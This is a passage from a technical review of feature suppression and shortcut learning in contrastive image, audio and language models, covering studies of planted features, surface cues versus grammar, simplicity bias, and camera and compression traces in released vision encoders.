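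Li and colleagues also give a reason why enlarging a contrastive network's output may not help. If an encoder is optimal for a small output, adding dimensions that are always zero leaves all the similarities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. They proved that the gradient at that point gives no direction for improvement. The network can therefore stay at or near a solution that omits features, even when it has room for them. In their experiment, doubling the representation from 512 to 1,024 dimensions left SimCLR's accuracy on the digit at about 16%.

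Prediction alone does not organise the features well. On ImageNet, a network trained only to fill in patches reached 43.7% accuracy, against 71.0% for the combined method and 71.1% for MoCo, the best contrastive method in the comparison. When Li and colleagues removed the augmentations that people had designed for photographs and kept only random cropping, the combined method lost the least accuracy, falling from 71.0% to 64.1%, while MoCo fell from 71.1% to 59.0% and SimCLR from 67.9% to 40.3%. The predictive loss thus replaced part, but not all, of the human judgement in the augmentations.

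For captions, Bleeker and colleagues used a target that required less computation. They added a loss for predicting a separate language model's representation of each caption. This raised the small model's score from 3 to 275 on one collection, compared with 409 without the planted numbers. On the other collection, the score reached only 71, compared with 364 without them.

A different approach is to learn in stages. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, train an encoder, group the images by its representations, and then train a new encoder that compares each image only with others in its group. If the first encoder relied on colour, the images in a group have similar colours, so the second encoder must find something else. After several rounds, they join the representations of all the encoders, which preserves what the earlier ones learned. Zhang and colleagues compared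 this with implicit feature modification and with feature dropout, which alters the input pictures to disrupt the features in use. The table gives probe accuracies for shape in the pictures with three features, for photographs and digits stored in separate channels of one image, and for smiling in photographs of celebrities:

| Method | Shape | Photograph's object | Digit | Smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
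| SimCLR | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Implicit feature modification | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Feature dropout | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Learning in stages | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

Learning in stages recovered the planted features without losing others, but it helped less with real faces, where feature dropout detected smiles better. The number of stages also matters. When Zhang and colleagues divided the images into only two groups at a time, the object in the photograph stayed suppressed for several rounds before accuracy suddenly rose.

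They also applied the method to CLIP and tested it on pairs of images that CLIP represents as similar despite a visible difference, such as which direction a rabbit faces. Average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 32.6%, but accuracy on direction fell from 26.7% to 6.7%. Part of the average gain may come from the extra training and from joining four representations.

How serious the problem looks depends on the baseline. In a separate comparison by Zhang and colleagues, SimCLR identified the photograph's object with an accuracy of 0.10, which is chance, while MoCo-v2, which keeps a large store of negatives, reached 0.77. Chen and colleagues had found that such a store did not help against random bits, so a result for one contrastive method and one planted feature may not hold for others.

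### Natural images and sounds

Planting a feature changes nothing else about the pictures, so an experimenter can establish cause and effect. But the planted codes are close to a worst case, because they survive every augmentation, identify images almost uniquely, and are unrelated to the content. In ordinary photographs, colour and background carry some information about the object, so a network that relies on them also learns something about the object. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their images are not fully realistic, and say that controlling competing features in large collections of real images is very hard. Their experiments show what can happen with a contrastive loss, but not how often it happens with natural data.

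Photographs of faces provide a more realistic test, since each one shows a person's age, gender and ethnicity. Li and colleagues trained SimCLR on such photographs and compared its features with those of networks trained on labels:

| Training | Age | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 43.9 | 78.1 | 61.7 |
| SimCLR's rival with a predictive loss | 50.0 | 87.2 | 61.2 |
| Labels for ethnicity only | 42.1 | 76.8 | 69.4 |
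| Labels for the property tested | 55.5 | 92.5 | 69.4 |

SimCLR was only slightly better at predicting age and gender than a network trained only on ethnicity labels. This looks like partial suppression. The predictive loss removed more than half of the shortfall in gender, and fine-tuning the whole network on labels removed nearly all of it, with SimCLR reaching 91.1% for gender. Suppression therefore matters most when developers use the features without fine-tuning or have few labels.

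A contrastive model showed a similar preference for one source when sounds were mixed. In *Whence the Voice?*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the model to match soundtracks with video frames and to mark where in the frame a sound came from. They then tested it on pairs of frames placed side by side, with their soundtracks mixed. The model located the dominant source acceptably in 61.7% of cases and the other source in 3.6%. Some of this gap follows from the definition of the dominant source as whichever one the model located better. Still, a model that marked both sources would have done much better on the other source. The test measured only what the model matched, so the model's representation may still contain information about the weaker source.

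Hu and colleagues based a training method on this preference. They let the model find one source, then used its location to separate the two and learn the other. When scored on both sources, the model reached 53.3% with the stages trained in sequence and 41.8% with them trained together. This supports the idea behind learning in stages, but the test scenes were artificial mixtures.

There is often little evidence that newer remedies work on natural data. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, replace the usual loss with one that compares the variation between images with the variation between two views of the same image. In a simulation with two informative measurements and sixteen irrelevant ones, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 85.3% accuracy with their method and 58.0% with SimCLR. They also trained networks on images of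 white blood cells and fine-tuned them to diagnose a form of leukaemia. In a test on only 24 patients, their method classified 75.0% correctly, against 66.7% for SimCLR, BYOL and DINO, a difference of two patients.

The most direct test on natural data changes what the model is trained on but keeps the same loss. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (Tonmoy, 2026) describes an audio model trained to match sounds with text. Adding a large amount of speech to the training data raised the model's accuracy on spoken keywords from 13.3% to 89.4% but lowered its accuracy on speakers' emotions from 34.8% to 21.1%. The model could match a recording with its text from the words alone, so it did not need the tone of voice.

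Tonmoy fine-tuned the model on 29,428 clips whose captions named an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter, but emotion accuracy did not change. A caption such as "a man yelling, ducks nearby" lets the model find the right clip by the ducks, without using the emotion. Fine-tuning on a collection a quarter of that size, in which actors spoke the same twelve sentences with different emotions, raised emotion accuracy to 50.8% but lowered keyword accuracy by five points. Because the words barely varied, emotion was one of the few features that could distinguish the clips.

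The two collections also differed in their recordings, so Tonmoy went back to the larger one and changed only the text. Making the captions within a batch more similar did not help. Reducing them to a small set that differed mainly in emotion raised accuracy by 8.9 points, averaged over three runs, though the model again did somewhat worse on keywords. The results come from one model, and most of the emotion tests used acted speech. But they show suppression in ordinary recordings, and that naming a human concept in the training data may not be enough for a contrastive model to learn it. In this case, the data also had to be arranged so that the model needed the concept to match captions with recordings.

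## Training experiments on surface cues and linguistic structure in language models

Unlike a contrastive model, a language model can ignore few features of its data, because it has to predict so many different words. Some features of a text are on the surface, such as the first word of a sentence, its length, or which words often appear side by side. Others depend on grammar or meaning, such as which verb belongs to the main clause. The log loss rewards a model for encoding both kinds, but it doesn't determine which kind the model will use when either would solve a later task.

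### Twenty tasks with two solutions

To test this, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020, *Learning Which Features Matter*) combined four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 tasks in which a model sorts sentences into two classes. The linguistic features are whether a sentence has an irregular past-tense verb, an adjective, a main verb ending in "-ing", or the grammar of "Sue is eager to sleep" as opposed to "Sue is likely to sleep". The surface features are whether a sentence starts with "the", contains "the", has "the" before "a", exceeds a certain length, or is in title case.

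During fine-tuning, the linguistic rule and the surface rule give the same label for every sentence. In the test sentences they disagree, which shows which rule the model learned. One task looks like this:

| Stage | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing"? | Contains "the"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No |
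| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes |

Every sentence has a verb in "-ing", so a model that follows the linguistic rule must identify whether that verb is the main one. The score runs from −1 to 1. When the two classes are the same size and the errors fall evenly on both, it equals $2a-1$, where $a$ is the share of test sentences that the model labels by the linguistic rule. A model that follows the linguistic rule 90% of the time then scores 0.8, and one that follows the surface rule 90% of the time scores −0.8.

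The researchers trained 12 RoBERTa-type networks, which learn to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. Three networks were trained on 1 million words of Wikipedia and self-published books, three on 10 million, three on 100 million and three on 1 billion. The comparison also included the public RoBERTa model, which was trained on about 30 billion words.

As a control, Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on each feature alone. Most scored close to perfect on sentences built from new templates, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned adjectives and the "eager" construction poorly. Fine-tuning adjusted the whole network, so these controls show that a feature is easy to learn from the pretrained weights. This is a looser standard than reading the feature from a frozen representation with a linear probe.

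On the ambiguous tasks, the networks trained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only the public RoBERTa often followed the linguistic one, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. The networks relied most on capitalisation, somewhat less on the presence and order of "the", and hardly at all on sentence length. When "the" perfectly predicted the label, the public RoBERTa usually relied on grammar instead, which none of the other networks did.

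Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a small share of the training sentences with counterexamples, for which only the linguistic rule gave the right label. The networks trained on 10 million or 100 million words switched to the linguistic rule when counterexamples made up between 0.3% and 1% of the training set. The billion-word networks switched at between 0.1% and 0.3%. The million-word networks never fully switched. The public RoBERTa partly followed the linguistic rule even without counterexamples, and in one task it needed only 10 counterexamples per 10,000 training sentences to switch.

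So the networks encoded most of these features long before they preferred to use them. More pretraining did not eliminate the surface rule, but it reduced the number of counterexamples needed to make the networks abandon it. Both rules fitted the ambiguous training data perfectly, so a more complex rule could not have made up for its complexity by reducing errors, as it does in the compression account. Pretraining must have made the linguistic rule easier to learn, an effect that Marty and colleagues suggested but did not test. This partly supports Wentworth's hope that later training will reuse concepts a network already has, though here that required pretraining on billions of words, even for simple points of grammar.

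The models trained on 1 billion and 30 billion words differ in more than the amount of data. The larger dataset, used for the public RoBERTa, also included news and web pages, and that model had the largest network size in the study. The study also covered a narrow range of features. The researchers dropped a task about whether a sentence contains two words with opposite meanings, because only the public RoBERTa could learn it even in isolation. Models may therefore need a lot of pretraining before they encode a feature that depends on meaning.

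Some later models learned to prefer linguistic features with much less text. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of data, reused some of the 20 tasks. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), most entries still preferred surface features, though this preference was generally weaker in those trained on more text. One entry, ELC-BERT, averaged clearly above zero, which indicates a linguistic preference, and sometimes beat Llama 2, a large model from Meta. Another entry, described in *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023), scored 27.7 on a scale from −100 to 100 after training on 100 million words, and −9.7 after training on 10 million. Both the amount of text and the design of the network therefore matter.

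*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) studies how models learn to turn statements into questions. For "The cat that has eaten can sleep", a rule based on word order moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "Has the cat that eaten can sleep?", while a rule based on grammar moves the main clause's "can". Models can learn either rule, depending on the sentences in the training data. The data affect which rule is simpler for the network, so a preference for simple rules doesn't by itself favour word order over grammar.

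### Which patterns models learn first

Language models learn surface statistics first. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, studied copies of the Pythia models saved throughout training. Pythia is a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers generated two kinds of nonsense text. In the first, each token appeared as often as in the training data, but in random order. In the second, each token depended only on the one before it. A model that has learned only token frequencies can predict the first kind as well as any model can, while a model that also relies on grammar will do worse because the text has none.

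The models' loss on both kinds of nonsense fell to its lowest point within the first few hundred training steps, and did so earlier for the random text. The loss then rose until about step 1,000, which suggests that the models had started to predict more structure than the nonsense contained. Later it fell again. By then the 12-billion-parameter model was predicting better towards the end of a passage than at the start, so it had probably begun to infer the kind of text from the passage itself. The smallest models instead got worse again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that larger models have room to keep simple surface statistics alongside more sophisticated features.

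To look beyond pairs of tokens, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, built networks that can capture dependencies among only a limited number of tokens. A version with $n$ layers captures dependencies among up to

$$2^{\,n-1}+1$$

tokens, which gives 3 tokens for two layers, 9 for four and 33 for six. The researchers used these networks to rewrite a collection of simple stories. The two-layer version produced phrases such as "hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

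A small version of BERT, the model that RoBERTa builds on, was trained on the original stories and tested on the rewritten ones. It stopped improving on the 3-token stories after about 10,000 steps and on the 9-token stories after about 30,000, but was still improving on the 33-token stories at 100,000. A small next-token predictor learned the stories in the same order.

However, a model can learn dependencies among more tokens without learning human concepts. Subject-verb agreement may involve only two words, while a copyright notice repeated on thousands of web pages involves dozens. Both studies also observed training without changing the training data. Barez and colleagues point out that controlled changes to the data would give the strongest evidence about its effects, but that researchers seldom make them at a realistic scale because of the cost.

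### What happens when researchers suppress syntax

Language models can learn grammatical structure suddenly during training. Transformers use attention, which lets the network draw on some words more than others when it computes a word's representation. Attention has many parallel parts, called heads, and some come to specialise in one grammatical relation, such as the link between a verb and its object. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT from three random starting points and measured how closely attention links between words matched the grammatical links in sentences. The match improved abruptly between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, while the loss fell steeply. Soon afterwards, the networks became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

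To test whether this attention pattern causes the grammatical ability, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in D(i)}\gamma(i,j)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}$ is the usual loss for filling in hidden words, $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises grammatical attention and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

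| Grammatical attention | Loss | Grammar test | Language tasks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on the grammar test. Suppressing grammatical attention throughout training therefore removed a good part of the networks' grammatical ability. Rewarding grammatical attention did not improve grammar and made the networks worse at predicting words and at other language tasks, presumably because it displaced other useful patterns.

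Briefly suppressing grammatical attention helped slightly, but the advantage faded with longer training, and the researchers had chosen 3,000 steps of suppression because it gave the lowest loss. When suppression continued, the networks developed another strategy at around step 6,000. Lifting the penalty during that change produced the worst networks, and after longer suppression the sudden jump in grammatical attention did not occur.

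In Chen and colleagues' view, simplicity bias favours grammatical attention, a structure that linguists recognise. They think networks adopt it early because it is simple, and that it can then crowd out less tidy patterns that also help predict words.

### Predicting sets of words instead of single words

If a model takes so much text to learn which features matter, a different training target might speed this up. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, start from the fact that many words can express the same meaning. In "this sticker can be placed here", "attached" or "put" would also do, but next-token training counts only "placed" as correct. Their loss adds up the probabilities of a set $T^*$ of interchangeable words, given the preceding text $S$:

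$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}=-\log\sum_{t\in T^*}p(t\mid S)$$

Suppose the original word is "placed", and a model gives it a probability of 0.2 and gives "attached" and "put" 0.15 each. The ordinary loss is 2.3 bits, while the concept loss, which adds the three probabilities together, is 1 bit. For each noun, verb or adjective, the procedure takes the model's 100 most probable next tokens and keeps as synonyms those whose representations closely resemble that of the original word. In another version, a related model trained to follow instructions picks the synonyms.

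The researchers used this loss to further train nine released, pretrained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on about two million tokens of text. The models' representations came to agree somewhat better with human judgements of similarity. They also predicted nouns, verbs and adjectives better, but text as a whole slightly worse, than models given the same amount of ordinary training. Accuracy rose a little on science questions but did not improve on common-sense ones. The gains depended on meaning, since replacing the synonyms with random words made the representations worse.

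The training probably changed mainly how prominent the features were. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Zhang and colleagues report similarity scores of 44.2 after ordinary training, 48.5 after concept training and 18.9 after training with random words. After they gave all three versions the same contrastive fine-tuning, the scores were 80.1, 79.8 and 79.9, so even the random-word version had kept the information needed to reach nearly the same score.

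Over many texts, a model lowers the ordinary loss by giving each synonym a probability that matches how often writers choose it, so the loss penalizes synonyms less than a single sentence suggests. Concept training removes the pressure to predict which synonym a writer will choose, so it might reduce a model's reliance on wording, but the study did not include a test that sets surface rules against linguistic ones.

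### Surface cues in large models

Large language models now train on trillions of words, far more than the public RoBERTa did, yet surface cues still help a lot on some tests. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave eight large models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The pairs came from two standard collections, MNLI and ANLI. In MNLI, words such as "not" in the second sentence often give away a contradiction. ANLI has fewer such cues because its annotators tried to fool strong models.

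The researchers then deleted every noun and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{changed}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c}$$

Here $s$ is the accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, which is one third. A model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps about 65% of its advantage over guessing. Without nouns, the large models that answered directly kept 36–70% of their advantage on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Size made little difference. The 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of OLMo 3, which were trained on the same data, kept 68% and 70% on MNLI.

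Memorisation of the test sentences is an unlikely explanation. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new pairs, based mostly on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. Some were in MNLI's style, and others lacked its usual cues. When the researchers deleted the nouns, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. The pattern reversed when they instead deleted grammatical words such as "not", which carry many of the cues.

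These results show that the cues are enough for a model when the nouns are removed, but a model may still use the full meaning when it has the full sentence. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, behaved differently and kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. This result comes from one model and 400 examples per collection, but it matters because many current models also reason before they answer.

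A model can also tie an answer to the grammatical pattern of a sentence. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. The models answered correctly 92–94% of the time with the sequence used in training, but only 40–51% of the time with a sequence from another subject. With these mismatched sequences, the largest model did no better than the smallest.

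The experiment's design explains part of the drop. The researchers used vague wording, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", to avoid giving away the subject. This left the sentence pattern as one of the few clues to which fact the question was about, so it was reasonable for the models to use it. The models also still gave the trained answer at least 90% of the time when the researchers replaced the key words with words of opposite meaning, which is stronger evidence of a shortcut.

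Shaib and colleagues found similar drops in models they had not fine-tuned. When GPT-4o labeled the mood of tweets, its accuracy on prompts reworded with synonyms was 69% for familiar patterns and 36% for unfamiliar ones. But they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, which would produce some gap even if familiarity had no effect. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because they don't know whether the model's training included these prompts. They did not test reasoning models.

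Shortcuts can also replace reasoning steps. A model asked where a novel's author was born may link the title directly to the country without identifying the author. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models handle multi-step questions, describes an experiment in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three when such direct links were unavailable.

A question that spread online in February 2026 shows what happens when a usually reliable cue fails. It asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance $d$ and measured how strongly seven open models favoured walking, as the log-probability of "walk" minus that of "drive". They compared this score with the one for a trip to a coffee shop. A model that fully took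 account of the car would favour driving at every distance. Instead, the two scores followed nearly the same curve:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)+\delta$$

The need for the car lowered the score by a roughly constant amount $\delta$, but distance still affected the score in the same way. Six of the models switched to recommending driving only at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, was right at every distance because it barely favoured walking to begin with. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was 0.9, so a shift of −2.5 was enough to make it recommend driving.

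Across a wider set of everyday problems, 14 models available in early 2026 chose correctly 84.2% of the time on average. Accuracy fell to 61.5% on problems where an object had to be at the destination, and ranged from 81.7% to 93.3% on the other kinds. Li and colleagues also built pairs of questions in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the need for the more laborious option. Claude Opus 4.6 always chose that option when it was necessary, but also chose it 18% of the time when it wasn't, compared with 10% for people. Some correct answers may therefore come from a bias toward the safer, more laborious option, which is another shortcut. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, distinguished the two versions about as well as people did.

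Scaling up a model seems to limit its shortcut errors to rarer cases more than it removes the shortcuts. Short distances usually favour walking, so a model sees few exceptions to learn from and makes most of its errors on them. Warstadt and colleagues found the same dependence on exceptions in a controlled setting, where networks with more pretraining needed fewer exceptions to give up a surface rule. Their larger networks had also seen more text, but in the OLMo comparisons, where mainly the number of parameters changed, reliance on surface cues stayed about the same. The gains therefore probably come more from the data than from the size of the network.

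## Shortcuts found in released image models

Developers train image models on very large collections, some with billions of captioned pictures, and researchers have checked many released models for shortcuts. Auditors did not choose the training data and usually cannot retrain the model, but they can change a cue and test the model again. This can show that the model responds to the cue and that the response leads to errors. However, an audit finds only the cues that somebody looks for, so it cannot show how many others a model relies on.

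### Text on X-rays, logos on trucks and people holding fish

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, a preprint, looked for cues without having to guess them in advance. Their method, BiLRP, shows which parts of two images make a network represent them as similar. It measures similarity by the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two representations and adds up the results. An older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), traces a single entry back to the image. It divides the entry's value among the units in the layer below according to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. BiLRP combines the traces from both images:

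$$\text{BiLRP}(x,x')=\sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x))\otimes\text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

Here $\Phi_k(x)$ is entry $k$ of the representation of image $x$, and $\otimes$ multiplies the share of each part of one image by the share of each part of the other. Suppose a representation has a single entry, which is 3 for one picture of a truck and 2 for another, so the similarity is 3 × 2 = 6. In the first picture, LRP assigns 2 of the 3 to a logo and 1 to the truck. In the second, it assigns 1.5 of the 2 to the logo and 0.5 to the truck. The two logos then account for 2 × 1.5 = 3, or half of the similarity, and the two trucks for 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The remaining 2.5 comes from pairing the logo in one picture with the truck in the other.

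Kauffmann and colleagues first examined PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions. Using BiLRP, they traced the similarity between scans of COVID-19 patients to text printed on the scans. A classifier that used PubMedCLIP's representations to detect COVID-19 was 88.6% accurate. It made no mistakes on scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative scans from a second, more varied source (ten of only 25). In the labelled data, none of the NIH scans showed COVID-19, whereas 62% of the training scans from the other source did. The classifier could therefore improve its accuracy by recognising the source, and the printed text made this easy.

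To check for similar problems elsewhere, the researchers took CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, another joint-embedding method. They trained linear classifiers on each model's representations to identify eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish in ImageNet photographs. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a text logo in the corner. All three models matched pictures of coho salmon by the person holding the fish, CLIP mainly by the face and the other two by the body. The researchers then pasted the logo onto every truck picture, and tested the fish pictures with and without people separately. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

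| Model | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

With the logo added, CLIP correctly classified 18 fewer of the 400 truck pictures. More than half of its errors were now "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the other models. Removing five text-sensitive filters from an early layer of CLIP raised its accuracy with the logo to 85.0% without lowering its accuracy on the original pictures. CLIP's representation therefore encoded the logo, and the classifier used it. Removing twenty filters lowered both accuracies to 81.2%.

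The fish results are less clear. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points on pictures with people, and most of its errors there involved fish that people often hold in photographs. But SimCLR lost about as much on pictures without people as on pictures with them, and even the network trained on labels lost 4.3 points when there were no people. That network also had an advantage, because it had already learned from ImageNet's labels to tell these fish apart.

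Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the differences to the training task. A person in the middle of a photograph appears in most crops, so a network can use the person to match them, while a logo in the corner is often cropped out. Printed words and faces help CLIP match a picture with its caption. They conclude that these shortcuts come more from the learning method than from the data, but the comparison only partly supports this because CLIP also learned from different pictures. The shortcuts relied on people and printed words, which are human concepts.

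Other cues are too fine for people to notice. PatchCore, a system that uses a pretrained network to find manufacturing defects, scored 0.92 out of 1 on a measure that reflects both missed defects and false alarms. The score fell to 0.85 when researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which removes fine pixel noise. With the better method, the score rose to 0.96 when they blurred all the pictures before training and testing. A BiLRP map can reveal a logo, but a trace that covers the whole picture would be much harder to spot, so researchers usually have to test for such traces directly.

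### Traces of cameras and compression

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) tested whether 47 released models encode which camera took a photograph and how the image was processed afterwards. Of these models, 24 were trained on images and text, such as CLIP, 11 were trained on labels, and 12 were self-supervised, including DINO and DINOv2. The researchers compressed ImageNet photographs with six JPEG settings and trained a linear probe on each model to identify the setting. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on some of the image-text models, compared with 17% for guessing, and were generally least accurate on the self-supervised models.

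To test whether image models encode which camera took a photograph, Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, along with the camera details stored in the files. They covered the central 95% of each picture because its subject can hint at the camera. Probes on the image-text models still identified the camera's maker more than 20% of the time, and in some cases more than 30%, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine makers.

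Some representations also strongly reflected the type of camera used. In one CLIP model, 70.0% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, either a smartphone or a conventional one. The figure was 54.1% for a DINOv2 model. For MoCo v3, another self-supervised model, it was 58.3%, slightly higher than for either of the networks trained on labels in this comparison. The models saw whole pictures in this test, so part of the effect may come from people photographing different things with their phones.

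To test whether the traces interfere with recognition, the researchers classified pictures by their nearest neighbours. In one arrangement, stored pictures of the correct class had the same compression as the test picture, and all the others had a different one. The second arrangement was the reverse. A model unaffected by compression would do equally well in both, but the image-text models did much better in the first. The difference was smallest for the self-supervised models. These arrangements are extreme because they need a new set of stored pictures for each test picture. When compression varied at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all pictures had the same setting.

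Ramos and colleagues also found interference in a test with real cameras. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with a digital camera that was usually older. Given one photograph of a pair, the models had to find the other. All of them did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the given photograph, and one fell from nearly perfect to below 85%.

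### Where the camera traces come from

Photographers tend to use longer lenses for football than for plots of land, so the lens gives some information about the subject. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) proposed that models learn camera traces because of correlations like this. The paper measured them with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two sets of categories are unrelated and 1 when one completely determines the other. Cramér's V between JPEG settings and object classes was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Models trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces, though their training also differed in minor ways.

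In a controlled test, Stojnić and colleagues added stronger correlations between JPEG settings and ImageNet classes, much as Chen and colleagues had added digits and random bits. They assigned each class one of 22 settings. Each image received its class's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise, so Cramér's V roughly equaled that probability. They then trained networks on the class labels.

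As the correlation increased, the networks encoded the JPEG setting more clearly and their object predictions depended more on it. Only strong correlations noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures. On test pictures compressed in the same pattern as the training pictures, accuracy rose with the correlation, so the networks with the strongest shortcut would have scored best on a standard test. With no correlation, a probe could barely identify the setting, and it did worse than on a network trained on the original ImageNet. ImageNet's small natural correlation may therefore be enough to make networks encode the setting, although training on randomly compressed images could also have taught the network to ignore compression.

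The planted correlation also made the networks encode resizing, camera maker and aperture more strongly, so they had probably become more sensitive to fine pixel detail. All the networks encoded the traces in their early layers. A network trained on the original ImageNet partly discarded them in its deeper layers, while one trained with a strong planted correlation kept them.

Stojnić and colleagues repeated the test with captions from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. About 40 million images in the version they used still had their camera details. They grouped the captions into 6,238 topics and created three sets of 6.4 million images. In the first set, a random sample, the association between topic and camera details (Cramér's V) was 0.255. They raised it to 0.396 in the second set by keeping only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of camera maker and settings.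 In the third, they lowered it to 0.166 by evening out the topics.

They trained a model with CLIP's loss on each set. The type of camera interfered most with the model trained on the 0.396 set, which was also the worst at recognising objects. The model trained on the 0.166 set was the best at recognising objects and tended to show the least interference. Probes for the camera details gave less consistent results. Choosing images by topic may also have made the 0.396 set less varied, which could partly explain that model's lower accuracy.

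Camera traces are sometimes a useful signal rather than a shortcut. Stojnić and colleagues found that the networks trained with strong JPEG correlations were better at distinguishing AI-generated images from real photographs.

### Removing the traces, and the case of DINOv2

Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies on networks trained on ordinary ImageNet labels. One was to add the augmentations used for DINOv2, which change colours, remove them or blur the image. The other adds a linear layer to a finished network and trains it against a classifier. The classifier learns to identify the JPEG setting from the layer's output, and the layer then learns to make the classifier's guesses as uninformative as possible while staying close to the original representation. The two steps alternate ten times. The table shows the accuracy of probes for the JPEG setting and camera maker, the accuracy on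 objects, and the gap in accuracy between favourable and unfavourable arrangements of compression or cameras:

| Training | JPEG setting | Camera maker | Objects | Gap from compression | Gap from cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 23.8 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Extra augmentations | 30.7 | 21.4 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 31.2 | 19.4 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7 | 18.9 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

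The added layer also reduced the camera traces, although it was trained only on JPEG settings. With both remedies in place, probes still did better than chance, but the traces had little effect on recognition. The augmentations also raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%, but weaker camera traces may not be the reason, since a network trained on recoloured and greyscale pictures should handle sketches better anyway. On released models, the added layer usually maintained object accuracy. It helped most on unusual pictures for the models most sensitive to the traces, and it sometimes lowered DINOv2's accuracy.

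DINOv2 trains without human labels or captions, yet it is among the models least affected by camera traces. If labels and captions steered models towards human concepts, it should be among the most affected. Stojnić and colleagues point out that a model trained without labels or captions has no human categories for the traces to correlate with. Ramos and colleagues instead suspect that the augmentations are the reason, since a trace that differs between two views of an image cannot help the model match them.

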